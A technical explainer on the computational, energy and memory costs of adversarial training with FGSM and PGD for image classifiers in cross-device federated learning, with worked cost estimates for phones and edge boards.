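# The cost of adversarial training on edge devices, and fast methods that reuse perturbations

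## Adversarial training and cross-device federated learning

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model more resistant to small, malicious changes to its inputs. At every stage of training, a program searches for changes that fool the current model, then trains the model on the changed inputs. Most research on the method concerns image classifiers in data centres, where computation is plentiful. Federated learning instead trains models on the phones or other machines that hold the data. These devices send back updated models but not the data. Training a robust model this way requires running the search on the devices, which multiplies the work of training. Faster versions of adversarial training reduce that work by reusing gradients or perturbations, but it is far from obvious that the savings are large enough, or of the right kind, for a phone that trains for a few minutes and may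 never train again.

### Adversarial examples and how to find them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a model gets it wrong. The change is called the perturbation, δ, and the limit is called the budget, ε. For images, the limit usually applies to each pixel separately. With ε = 8/255, a common choice, each pixel's brightness can change by at most 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

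Such small changes work because there are so many of them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* using a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. With n inputs and weights of average size m, an attacker who shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by ε·m·n. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 values. If the weights have an average size of 0.1, shifting one value by 8/255 moves the sum by about 0.003, while shifting all of them in the right direction moves it by about 9.6. Random shifts of the same size would largely cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

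To find the right direction for each pixel of a neural network's input, the attacker needs two computations. A forward pass runs the input through the layers and yields the output and the loss L(θ, x, y), which measures how wrong the model with weights θ is about input x with true label y. A backward pass then works from the loss back through the layers and computes gradients: how much the loss would change with each weight or, here, with each pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step of the full budget along the sign of the input gradient:

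x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and computes a new gradient before each one. (Despite the name, the attack climbs: it descends on the negative of the loss.) PGD-K, with K steps of size α, usually starts from a random perturbation δ₀ inside the budget and repeats

δₜ₊₁ = Π( δₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + δₜ, y)) ),  for t = 0, …, K − 1

The projection Π clips each pixel's change to the range from −ε to +ε. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a version that also keeps each pixel's value between 0 (black) and 1 (white).

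Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 120 out of 255, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used this budget and step size for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The pixel can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Say the random start puts it at 127.

- **Step 1.** The gradient at this pixel is +0.03. Only the sign counts, so the pixel goes up by 2 to 129, and the projection returns it to 128.
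- **Step 2.** All the other pixels have moved too, and a new forward and backward pass gives a gradient of −0.01 here. The pixel goes down by 2, to 126.

FGSM, given a positive gradient at the original image, would have put the pixel at 128 and left it there.

### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote its goal as a min-max problem:

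min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation that most raises the loss on each input. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts the weights to keep the average E of these worst-case losses low. In practice, the program takes a minibatch (a small group of training examples), runs PGD-K on it against the current weights, and updates the weights as usual on the perturbed inputs. It then discards the perturbations and computes new ones for the next minibatch, so every weight update requires K extra forward and backward passes. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps on CIFAR-10.

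Danskin's theorem, from optimisation, gives a reason to expect adversarial training to work. Under certain smoothness conditions, a weight update computed at the perturbation that maximises the loss lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks violate these conditions, and PGD only approximates that perturbation, so the case for the procedure is mostly empirical. In Mądry and colleagues' runs, the adversarial loss fell steadily.

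In an early experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, training on random noise gave little protection against adversarial examples. Their handwritten-digit network initially misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training on FGSM examples reduced the error to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size reduced it only to 86.2%. However, Mądry and colleagues found that when the perturbation budget is large, a network trained with FGSM can learn the narrow set of examples FGSM produces and still have no robustness to PGD.

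They also found that robustness requires a bigger model. Some of their smallest networks predicted the same class for every input when trained against PGD, although they could learn the task well enough from ordinary images. Those networks were tiny (the series began with layers of two and four filters), so the result doesn't rule out robust models on phones, but it does limit how far a model can be shrunk to offset the computation the attack adds.

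### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a specified attack, so it depends on which attack is used. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. The three figures under attack are upper limits, since a better attack might lower them.

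Weak attacks had in fact flattered a good many defences by 2020. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, responded with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning:

- Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on the usual cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD on a loss that stays the same when the model's outputs are all larger or smaller by a constant factor. With very large outputs the cross-entropy gradient can round to zero, and plain PGD then fails even where adversarial examples exist.
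- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's decision.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients, only random changes and the model's outputs.

Under AutoAttack, an input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one, by more than ten percentage points in 13 cases. A CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 44.04%. One from free adversarial training, a variant of their procedure that takes less compute, had 41.47%, against a published 46.19%. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) notes that AutoAttack is still a popular benchmark. FGSM or short PGD attacks alone are not a serious test of a fast training method.

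### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, wanted to train models on the photos and typed text on people's phones without collecting that data. Their algorithm, federated averaging, works in rounds. The server sends the current model to a random group of clients, the devices that hold the data and train on it. Each client splits its examples into minibatches and makes one or more passes over them, updating the weights after every minibatch, then returns the resulting model. The server averages the returned models, weighting each by its client's number of examples.

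If two clients with 100 and 300 examples return 0.2 and 0.6 for the same weight, the new value is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.5. A client with 200 examples that makes one pass in minibatches of 20 performs only ten updates per turn.

Averaging the weights of separately trained networks can produce a useless model. McMahan and colleagues saw this with two networks trained to classify digits, which had started from different random weights. When both started from the same weights, the averaged model did better on the full training set than either network. Federated averaging starts every round from a shared model, but the clients' data still differ, since one person's photos are not a fair sample of everyone's. Each client's model moves towards weights that suit its own data, so the models diverge. This divergence is called client drift, and it can grow when clients take more local steps between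 averages.

The algorithm also assumes that communication is more limited than computation. McMahan and colleagues expected uploads of 1 MB per second or less, and for many kinds of model they considered computation on a phone "essentially free" by comparison. So they had clients compute more to communicate less often. That assumption has not held up for large models. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, reported from Google's experience that phones' computation and memory had become the main bottleneck, and that practical systems could reliably train only models with millions of parameters. Adversarial training increases the demand for both computation and memory.

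### What sets cross-device learning apart

Federated learning covers two settings, which *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) named cross-silo and cross-device. In cross-silo learning, the clients are organisations, such as hospitals that are not allowed to pool their records. In cross-device learning, they are phones or other small devices.

| | Cross-silo | Cross-device |
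|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | Typically 2 to 100 | Up to 10 billion |
| Availability | Almost always | A fraction at any time, often varying with the hour |
| Participation | Possible in every round | Probably once per training task |
| State kept between rounds | Yes | None to rely on |
| Clients lost during a round | Few | 5% or more |

A hospital with a server room could run adversarial training much as a data centre does. The difficulty lies in the right-hand column.

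Any given device rarely takes part in training. Avent and colleagues put a typical round at 50 to 5,000 devices and a typical training run at 500 to 10,000 rounds. If 300 of ten million phones take part in each of 1,000 rounds, there are 300,000 turns in total, or three for every hundred phones. *Federated Reconstruction* (2021) therefore assumes that a client usually takes part at most once during training. Each client's dataset is also small. McMahan and colleagues expected far more clients than examples per client.

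Each phone's turn to train is also short. The phones in *Applied Federated Learning* (2018), an account of training for Google's keyboard, trained only while charging, idle and on an unmetered network, so most training happened in the evening and around midnight. *FedScale* (2021), a benchmark that draws on a week of records from 136,000 users, reports that a phone is typically available for a few minutes, about the length of a training round, and that phones differ in speed by an order of magnitude. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes a Google system in which between 6% and 10% of devices dropped out of a round even with ordinary training. If adversarial training makes each update take several times as long, more phones will presumably run out of time, starting with the slowest.

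Some of these limits are deliberate, so better hardware would not remove them. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes a timer that stops each phone from training again too soon. Differential privacy guarantees that the finished model depends very little on any one person's data, and the guarantee is stronger when each person contributes less often. The wait could be 144 hours in Google's earlier system.

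*A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) warns that many rounds are likely to pass before a client returns, and that whatever it stored will by then be stale and may slow training down. This would apply to a perturbation saved on a phone for its next turn. The server can't easily store this data instead. Howlader, Xie and colleagues (2025) calculated in *FEDOAED* that keeping one 40 MB model for each of only a thousand clients takes 40 GB. Within a single turn, a client can keep whatever fits in its memory.

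All this applies to training on the device itself, but the term "federated learning" now covers other arrangements too. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which phones upload encrypted data and secure hardware on the server does the training. One reason for this design was that computing gradients on phones had limited the size of the models.

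### The doubt about adversarial training on phones

Federated learning also makes robustness more important. When a server sends its model to thousands of phones, any attacker who owns one of them gets the weights and can compute the gradients that FGSM and PGD need. Avent and colleagues drew this conclusion in 2019 and explained why the usual defence, adversarial training, might not work in federated learning.

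Adversarial training can need many epochs, or passes over the training data, before it gives much robustness. Avent and colleagues pointed out that in cross-device learning, each training sample may come up only a limited number of times. Researchers had developed the method mainly for data drawn from a single distribution, and its behaviour on clients with differing data was unclear. Choosing ε, the limit on the size of perturbations, is harder when nobody may inspect the data first. Generating adversarial examples also takes a lot of computation. Researchers had tried to reduce it by reusing the examples, but Avent and colleagues wrote that "these approaches would still require significant compute resources from clients", and that the extra work could worsen shortages of memory and power. New techniques for robust training on devices might be necessary.

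They raise all this as open questions, without measurements. Their two main worries need different remedies. An attack that needs less computation would ease the shortage of computing power, but it would not by itself help with a sample that a phone trains on only once or twice.

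## How much computation an adversarial example takes

A standard training step takes one forward and one backward pass, and PGD-K adds K more of each. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this count to estimate that adversarial training takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as standard training. PGD-7 would multiply the computation by about 8 and PGD-10 by about 11.

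*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a general text on the subject, gives the same rule for a single minibatch. It adds that a full training run may take more computation than this rule implies, because the model may need extra epochs to learn the harder task. Running the finished model takes no more computation than running an ordinary one.

The attack steps also have to run one after another, because each step starts from the perturbation that the previous step produced (Johnson and Rim, 2026, *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*). A faster processor shortens each pass, but the ten steps of PGD-10 still cannot run in parallel.

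### What an attack step can skip

The K + 1 rule is inexact because it counts all backward passes equally, although those for the attack take less computation than those for training. The attack needs only some of the gradients that training needs.

A layer that multiplies 512 inputs by a 512 by 512 matrix of weights performs 262,144 multiplications in the forward pass. In the backward pass, the layer receives the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs. Training computes two more gradients from it, each taking another 262,144 multiplications. It uses the gradient with respect to the weights to update them, and passes the gradient with respect to the inputs to the layer below. An attack does not update the weights, so it needs only the input gradients, which it computes layer by layer back to the pixels.

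If a forward pass costs 1, a training step therefore costs about 3 and an attack step about 2. Relative to standard training, PGD-K costs

(3 + 2K) / 3

By this count, training with PGD-10 takes 7.7 times as much computation as standard training, rather than 11 times, and training with PGD-7 takes 5.7 times as much, rather than 8. Even a single-step attack such as FGSM adds two thirds to the computation of standard training.

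Whether a program makes this saving depends on how it computes gradients. In PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, the ordinary backward call computes gradients for every trainable weight as well as for the perturbation, and the attack then discards the weight gradients. A program can avoid this wasted work by freezing the weights during the attack or, in recent versions of PyTorch, by requesting only the gradient with respect to the perturbation. Otherwise, an attack step takes 3 units of computation, the same as a training step, and the factor is K + 1.

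*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) gives a count of this kind, made with PyTorch's own counter of arithmetic operations. The training in question used PGD-10 with TRADES, a loss that compares the model's outputs on clean and perturbed images. One training step cost as much as 27 forward passes:

- 20 for the ten attack steps, at 2 each
- 1 for a forward pass on the clean images, whose outputs the attack needs
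- 2 for running the clean and the perturbed images forward to compute the loss
- 4 for a backward pass through both sets of images

That is nine times the computation of a standard step. Keeping the clean outputs from the attack could save one forward pass. Plain PGD-10 trains only on the perturbed images, so its total is 23.

The same accounting applies to language models. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) puts an attack step at about 4ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, compared with the usual estimate of 6ND for a training step. Some of these attacks perturb a layer inside the network instead of the input, so the backward pass can stop at that layer and the step takes even less computation.

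### Timings on graphics cards

Two sets of timings can be used to check both rules. Shafahi and colleagues trained large image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and its 100-class version, CIFAR-100. Johnson and Rim used a desktop graphics card to train a much smaller network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

| Training | K + 1 | (3 + 2K) / 3 | Measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-2, CIFAR-100 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.5 | Shafahi and colleagues |
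| PGD-7, CIFAR-100 | 8 | 5.7 | 6.4 | Shafahi and colleagues |
| PGD-7, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 5.7 | 6.9 | Shafahi and colleagues |
| PGD-10, MNIST | 11 | 7.7 | 6.0 | Johnson and Rim |
| PGD-40, MNIST | 41 | 27.7 | 20.5 | Johnson and Rim |

On CIFAR, the measured factors fall between those given by the two rules. PGD-7 raised the training time on CIFAR-10 from 13 hours to almost four days.

On MNIST, even the lower estimate is too high. Johnson and Rim found that an epoch with K attack steps took about 5.4 + 2.65K seconds, so each attack step added about half the time of standard training. This is probably because a standard step includes work that the attack doesn't repeat, such as loading the images and updating the weights. With a small network and minibatches of 30, that work takes much of the time. The refined rule is a reasonable estimate for larger networks, but the actual factor depends on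 the program and the model.

### Attacking part of each minibatch

A program can also attack only a share r of the images in each minibatch and leave the others clean. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2026), in *Federated Adversarial Training with Transformers*, did this with half of each minibatch and PGD-7. They put the cost at

1 + rK = 1 + 0.5 × 7 = 4.5

times that of standard training. Their formula prices an attack step like a training step. If the attack skips the weight gradients, the factor is 1 + 2rK/3, or 3.3.

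Both formulas assume that the perturbed images replace their clean originals. If the program also keeps the originals, the weight update processes more images and the factor increases by r. With r = 1 and K = 10, this gives 8.7, which is the factor for TRADES without the redundant forward pass.

Sending the model takes the same time with or without the attack. Aldahdooh and colleagues therefore concluded that computation on the clients, not bandwidth, is the bottleneck in federated adversarial training. They considered their workload typical of cross-silo rather than cross-device learning. That judgement rests on the size of their models as well as on the attack. The models had 22 to 86 million parameters, and each client had to upload 82 to 330 MiB per round.

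### One round on a small device

How many seconds these factors add up to depends on the network, the images and the device. *FedProphet* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for federated adversarial training on devices with little memory, gives enough detail for an example. Each client takes 30 training steps per round on minibatches of 64 CIFAR-10 images. The network is VGG16, a convolutional image classifier, and the operation counts listed for its parts add up to 20.1 billion per forward pass.

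That figure must cover the whole minibatch. VGG16 needs about 0.314 billion multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition) for one image of 32 by 32 pixels, and 64 × 0.314 is 20.1. One round then takes:

- **Standard training:** 3 × 20.1 billion × 30 = 1.8 trillion operations
- **PGD-10:** 23 × 20.1 billion × 30 = 13.9 trillion operations

Dividing by the peak speeds that Tang and colleagues list gives the shortest conceivable times for the round:

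| Device | Peak speed, trillion operations per second | Standard training | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1650m, a laptop graphics card | 3.1 | 0.6 s | 4.5 s |
| Jetson TX2, a small computer for robots and cameras | 1.3 | 1.4 s | 10.7 s |
| GPU of the A12, an iPhone chip from 2018 | 0.5 | 3.6 s | 28 s |
| VC709, a board with a reprogrammable chip | 0.1 | 18 s | 139 s |

These times are probably half what they should be, because manufacturers usually count a multiply-add as two operations when they state a peak speed, while the 20.1 billion figure counts it as one. Counting it as two in both figures doubles the time for PGD-10 to 21 seconds on the TX2, 55 seconds on the A12 and more than four and a half minutes on the VC709.

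Larger images increase the computation much more than a longer attack would. For photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, Tang and colleagues used ResNet34, another convolutional network, which takes 118 billion multiply-adds per minibatch of 32. That is almost twelve times as much per image as VGG16 takes on CIFAR-10. Thirty training steps with PGD-10 would take the GPU of the A17, an iPhone chip from 2023, at least 78 seconds, compared with 10 seconds for standard training.

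The number of images matters just as much. Thirty minibatches of 64 make 1,920 images, nearly four passes over the roughly 500 that each client holds in this simulation. A phone that makes one pass over 200 small images does about a tenth of that work. At peak speed, the A12 could finish it with PGD-10 in about 6 seconds. So the attack alone doesn't make adversarial training impractical on a phone, at least for small images and a short turn.

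### Why real devices take longer

Processors rarely come near their peak speed in training. *DART* (2025), a study of robust federated learning, includes measurements on a Jetson Orin Nano, which is advertised at up to 67 trillion operations per second. An ordinary training step on 64 small images with the network ResNet-18 took 0.39 seconds. Even the heavier version of ResNet-18 that is common for such images needs only about 0.2 trillion operations per step, so the board ran at less than 1% of its advertised speed. This is partly because the advertised figure is for low-precision arithmetic, which training seldom uses.

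A processor also sits idle while waiting for data. *Characterizing the Performance of Accelerated Jetson Edge Devices* (2025), a study of ordinary training on three types of Jetson, lists slower shared memory and varied storage among these boards' differences from workstations. When a model doesn't fit in memory, swapping can take longer than the computation.

If the A12 reached a quarter of its peak speed, the 30 steps on CIFAR-10 would take about half a minute with standard training and nearly four minutes with PGD-10. A phone that is typically available for only a few minutes could easily finish the standard training but might well not finish PGD-10.

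Some edge devices can't train on a GPU. On a Jetson Nano, according to *Accelerated Training on Low-Power Edge Devices* (2025), the GPU trained ResNet-18 about ten times as fast as the CPU at nearly the same power. The Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, has to train on its CPU. In *PowerTrain* (2024), it trained about a hundred times more slowly than a Jetson Orin. At that ratio, a round of adversarial training that took one minute on the Orin would take about 100 minutes on the Pi.

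*On-device Training*, a survey by Zhu, Voigt and colleagues (2022), describes further limits on phones. Apps share the processor, the battery is small, and a hot chip slows down to cool off. Standard training may end before the chip gets that hot, but adversarial training runs several times as long and is more likely to trigger the slowdown. It would then take longer than expected from the number of operations alone.

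Tang and colleagues simulated competition from other apps, such as a 4K video player, by multiplying each device's peak speed by a random number between 0 and 1. Half of all turns then take more than twice the minimum time, and one in ten takes more than ten times the minimum. With ten clients per round, the chance that at least one runs below a tenth of its peak speed is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, so a server that waits for every client would be severely delayed in about two-thirds of rounds.

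This is harsher than the practice at Google, where phones train only while idle and charging. But the simulation is too lenient in another respect, because each of its two pools of ten devices contains just one phone chip. Most of the others are graphics cards for laptops and desktops, including one rated at 33 trillion operations per second.

### Measured time and energy

Measurements of PGD training on an actual phone, Jetson or Raspberry Pi are hard to find. Most published figures for such devices come from simulations or operation counts. *FADE* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier method for training on weak devices, reports the cost of PGD-10 only as counts of operations and parameters.

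The existing measurements each cover only part of the question. *RobustEdge* (2023) reports energy readings from a Raspberry Pi 4 that was detecting adversarial examples, not training on them. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) covers the electricity and carbon emissions of adversarial training, but on NVIDIA graphics cards and with an allowance for data-centre cooling. In *Towards Sustainable SecureML* (2024), robust models used more energy than ordinary ones, and energy use rose with the perturbation size ε. A larger ε alone adds no passes, so the increase presumably has another cause, such as longer training.

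A better procedure exists for ordinary federated learning. *RELIEF* (2026), which presents a method for devices that differ in their sensors and speed, first uses simulations that assume time is proportional to the number of operations and take energy figures from datasheets. It then runs the method on Jetson AGX Orin boards and measures time, power and communication. The same procedure could be used for adversarial training, and running it with PGD would resolve much of the uncertainty.

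Until someone runs it, the measurements in *DART* allow a rough estimate. The ordinary training step on the Orin Nano used 1.43 joules, and thirty such steps take about 12 seconds and 43 joules. If time and energy both grow by the refined factor of 7.7, PGD-10 would need about 90 seconds and 330 joules. A single turn would then use less than 1% of a phone battery, which holds roughly 50,000 joules.

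The assumption that time and energy grow together is weak. *DART* also covers three methods that make models robust by augmenting the training images, without PGD. The slowest took 21 times as long per step as ordinary training but used less than six times the energy, presumably because the processor spent much of that time waiting. PGD keeps the processor busy with the same kind of work as training, so its energy use should follow its running time more closely. On these numbers, time would limit a phone that trains once or twice long before battery charge did.

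## How much memory adversarial training takes

A phone with too little memory may fail on the first minibatch, whereas a slow phone may still finish a short round of training. The attack multiplies the computation but adds little to peak memory, the largest amount in use at any moment. Memory is a problem mainly because accurate robust models are large and the usual ways to save memory slow every attack step.

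### What fills the memory

During training, a program holds in memory the model's weights, a gradient for each weight, and any values the optimiser needs between updates. Momentum, a common way of smoothing the updates, adds one number per weight. The program also keeps the activations, which are the layers' intermediate outputs, until the backward pass has used them. A program that only makes predictions can discard each layer's output as soon as the next layer has read it. Zhu and colleagues put the memory for training at 5 to 100 times that for prediction, depending on the size of the inputs and minibatches.

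Activations take so much space because there is a separate set for every image. *A New Frontier of AI* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a convolutional layer with 64 filters of 3 by 3 pixels, applied to 32 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. The layer has 1,728 weights, which take 7 kB at four bytes each. Its output has 2.1 million values and takes 8.4 MB, about 1,200 times as much.

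The balance differs between whole networks. Sohoni, Aberger and colleagues (2019), in *Low-Memory Neural Network Training*, calculated a total of 404.8 MB for WideResNet-28-2, a small image classifier with 1.46 million weights. Tang and colleagues give totals of 302 MB for VGG16 and 1,130 MB for ResNet34. Subtracting the weights, gradients and momentum from each total leaves roughly the share of the activations:

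| | WideResNet-28-2 | VGG16 | ResNet34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minibatch | 100 images, 32 × 32 | 64 images, 32 × 32 | 32 images, 224 × 224 |
| Weights | 6 MB | 61 MB | 86 MB |
| Gradients and momentum | 12 MB | 122 MB | 171 MB |
| Activations and buffers | 387 MB | 119 MB | 873 MB |
| Total | 405 MB | 302 MB | 1,130 MB |

Activations make up 96% of the memory used for WideResNet-28-2 and 77% for ResNet34, but only 39% for VGG16. Most of VGG16's weights are in its late layers, where a small image has shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels or smaller and produces few activations.

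A network with fewer weights doesn't necessarily need much less memory. MobileNetV2-1.4, a network designed for phones, has 4.3 times fewer parameters than the standard ResNet-50, but its activations are only 1.1 times smaller (Cai, Gan and colleagues, *TinyTL*, 2020).

### Why an attack pass needs less

Training needs the stored activations mostly for the gradients of the weights, which an attack doesn't compute. Cai and colleagues show this with the equations for a linear layer, which turns its input aᵢ into the output aᵢ₊₁ = aᵢW + b. Given the gradient of the loss L with respect to the output, the backward pass computes

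∂L/∂aᵢ = ∂L/∂aᵢ₊₁ · Wᵀ

∂L/∂W = aᵢᵀ · ∂L/∂aᵢ₊₁

∂L/∂b = ∂L/∂aᵢ₊₁

Only the second equation contains the activation aᵢ. For example, a layer might have two inputs, 2 and −1, weights of 0.5 and 3, and a single output whose gradient is 0.1. The gradients for the inputs are 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, whatever the inputs were. The gradients for the weights are 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1, so the program must have kept the inputs to compute them. The same holds for convolutions.

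Non-linear layers, most often ReLU, sit between the linear ones. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. In the backward pass, it lets the gradient through where its input was positive and sets it to zero elsewhere. Recording which inputs were positive takes one bit per value instead of the usual 32, which would shrink the 8.4 MB in Moon and colleagues' example to 0.26 MB. Some other functions, such as the sigmoid, need the full 32 bits.

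Common software doesn't make this saving by default. *Lowering PyTorch's Memory Consumption for Selective Differentiation* (Bhatia and Dangel, 2024) measured the peak memory of ResNet-101, a large image classifier, on 64 photographs. PyTorch used 7.83 GiB whether it prepared to compute gradients for all the weights or only for the input, as an attack does. Changing the convolutions so that they no longer stored their inputs made almost no difference, because the ReLU layers before them still stored the same values. With a ReLU that stored only a mask, peak memory fell to 5.24 GiB and the run time did not change. The mask took a byte per value because PyTorch had no smaller type for it.

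The saving was only a third because of batch normalisation, a layer that rescales its inputs to a standard mean and variance. In training mode, it computes these from the current minibatch, so changing one input changes the scaling of all the others, and the backward pass needs the stored values to account for this. In evaluation mode, the mean and variance are fixed, so the layer only multiplies by and adds constants and has nothing to store. For MobileNetV3-L, another network for phones, Bhatia and Dangel cut the memory of an attack-style pass from 2.82 to 1.91 GiB with batch normalisation in training mode, and to 0.87 GiB in evaluation mode. A program could switch to evaluation mode for the attack and back for the weight update, although it would then attack a slightly different function from the one it trains.

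### More steps, the same peak

PGD-10 can free each step's activations before starting the next, so it has to keep only the perturbation between steps. For 64 CIFAR-10 images, this takes 64 × 3,072 × 4 bytes, or 0.8 MB. Memory use peaks during the weight update, which standard training also needs. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reports the same peak of 1.39 GB for FGSM and PGD training when both kept a running average of the weights, though PGD took 3.5 times as long.

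Some variants do raise peak memory use. A method that stores a perturbation for every training image needs space for all of them. The TRADES loss roughly doubles activation memory because the weight update needs activations for both the clean and the perturbed images. Tang and colleagues rejected a loss of this kind for weak devices because it would have had the same effect as doubling the minibatch.

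The weight update sets the peak memory use, so reducing the memory for the attack pass doesn't by itself let a larger model fit. It helps when the device runs short of memory, because the attack steps may fit even if the weight update does not. For VGG16 with fixed normalisation, an attack pass on 64 images needs roughly 100 MB, a third of what the weight update needs. The weights take 61 MB, the input and output of the widest layer about 34 MB, and the masks a few more.

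### Updating only part of the model

If activations are needed mainly for weight gradients, a device can save memory by training fewer weights. Cai and colleagues calculated the memory for adapting a trained phone-sized network to new kinds of images, in minibatches of eight, and measured the accuracy. These are their results for photographs of aircraft, without adversarial training:

| Parameters updated | Memory | Accuracy |
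|---|---|---|
| All | 391 MB | 86.0% |
| Normalisation layers and last layer | 192 MB | 68.1% |
| Biases | 32 MB | 63.2% |
| Last layer | 31 MB | 44.9% |

The bias b is added to a layer's output, so its gradient is the gradient of that output and needs no stored activation. Normalisation layers have few parameters, but some of these parameters multiply the activations, so computing their gradients requires the stored inputs. The 32 MB figure is probably too low because Cai and colleagues counted the network's group normalisation layers as linear, although these layers also compute their mean and variance from the data.

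Adversarial training removes part of the advantage of training only the last layer. Standard last-layer training runs the frozen layers forward only, but an attack has to pass the gradient back through them to the pixels, whichever weights the program then updates. If a forward pass through the network takes 1 unit of compute, a step of standard last-layer training takes little more than 1, and PGD-10 adds 20. The attack makes last-layer training take about 21 times as much compute, compared with 7.7 times when all the weights are updated. The total is still slightly lower, at 21 units instead of 23. The attack needs about as much memory as training the biases, since both pass a gradient through frozen weights.

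The same limit applies to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model and trains small added matrices. LoRA removes nearly all the memory for gradients and optimiser state but only about a third of the arithmetic, because the gradient still has to pass through every frozen layer (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026, *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*).

Akbulut, Geier and Schlichtmann (2026), in *MemFLoRA*, designed a version for convolutional networks that stores one bit per ReLU value, keeps the normalisation fixed, and trains only matrices that act on a much narrower form of each layer's input. This reduced peak memory by 95% to 97% compared with updating the whole network. An attack could use the same stored values, but Akbulut and colleagues tested the method on recognising activities from motion sensors, not on adversarial training.

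Some adversarial training updates only some of a model's parameters. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compares FGSM and PGD for adapting trained models, including with partial updates, and reports that partial updates save time. This approach requires a suitable trained model to start from, and any frozen layer that is vulnerable to adversarial examples stays vulnerable.

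### Why robust models need more memory

Mądry and colleagues had found that very small networks could fail to learn anything useful under PGD training. Tang and colleagues compared more realistic sizes in simulated federated adversarial training, and measured robust accuracy with PGD-20:

| Data | Model | Relative memory | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small (CNN3) | 1 | 66.57% | 54.33% |
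| CIFAR-10 | Large (VGG16) | 5 | 79.74% | 56.76% |
| Caltech-256 | Small (CNN4) | 1 | 25.64% | 13.49% |
| Caltech-256 | Large (ResNet34) | 5 | 46.56% | 19.76% |

On CIFAR-10, the large model used five times as much memory as the small one. Its clean accuracy was 13 percentage points higher, but its robust accuracy was only 2.4 points higher. The small model got a third of ordinary images wrong. On Caltech-256, a set of larger photographs in 256 classes, the large model was clearly better on both measures.

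How much memory a phone has free depends on what else is running. Tang and colleagues assumed that between 0% and 20% of a device's memory is free. Under that assumption, an A12 phone with 4 GB would lack the 302 MB needed for VGG16 in 38% of its turns, and an A17 phone with 8 GB would lack the 1,130 MB needed for ResNet34 in 71%.

That looks pessimistic for a new, expensive phone. Geyko and colleagues could use nearly 6 of an iPhone 17 Pro's 12 GB for one app, enough for either network several times over. But their app had special permission to use more memory and ran in the foreground with the screen on. In the background, an ordinary task lost access to the graphics processor within seconds. Federated training usually runs in the background on an idle phone, so it may not get the same resources. Moon and colleagues, who work at Samsung, write that the company's quality assurance team rejects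 in-house apps that take too much memory, because many other apps may already be loaded.

### Swapping at every attack step

A device that runs short of memory can move weights and activations to slower storage and fetch them back when a layer needs them. This is called memory swapping, and the device repeats it in every pass of an attack.

Suppose a phone with an A12 chip has 60 MB free for VGG16, the minimum that Tang and colleagues reserve in their simulations. The other 242 MB must move to storage and back in each pass. This 484 MB of traffic takes 0.32 seconds at the 1.5 GB per second they list for the device. With standard training, swapping takes about 10 seconds in a round of 30 training steps. PGD-10 requires 330 passes, so swapping takes 106 seconds, two to four times as long as the computation at peak speed.

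This assumes that an attack pass stores as much as a weight update, which is true of PyTorch's default convolutions. If each attack pass needed only 100 MB, the excess would be 40 MB instead of 242 MB, and swapping would take about 26 seconds in total. Saving memory in attack passes therefore helps more on a device that has to swap than on one with enough memory.

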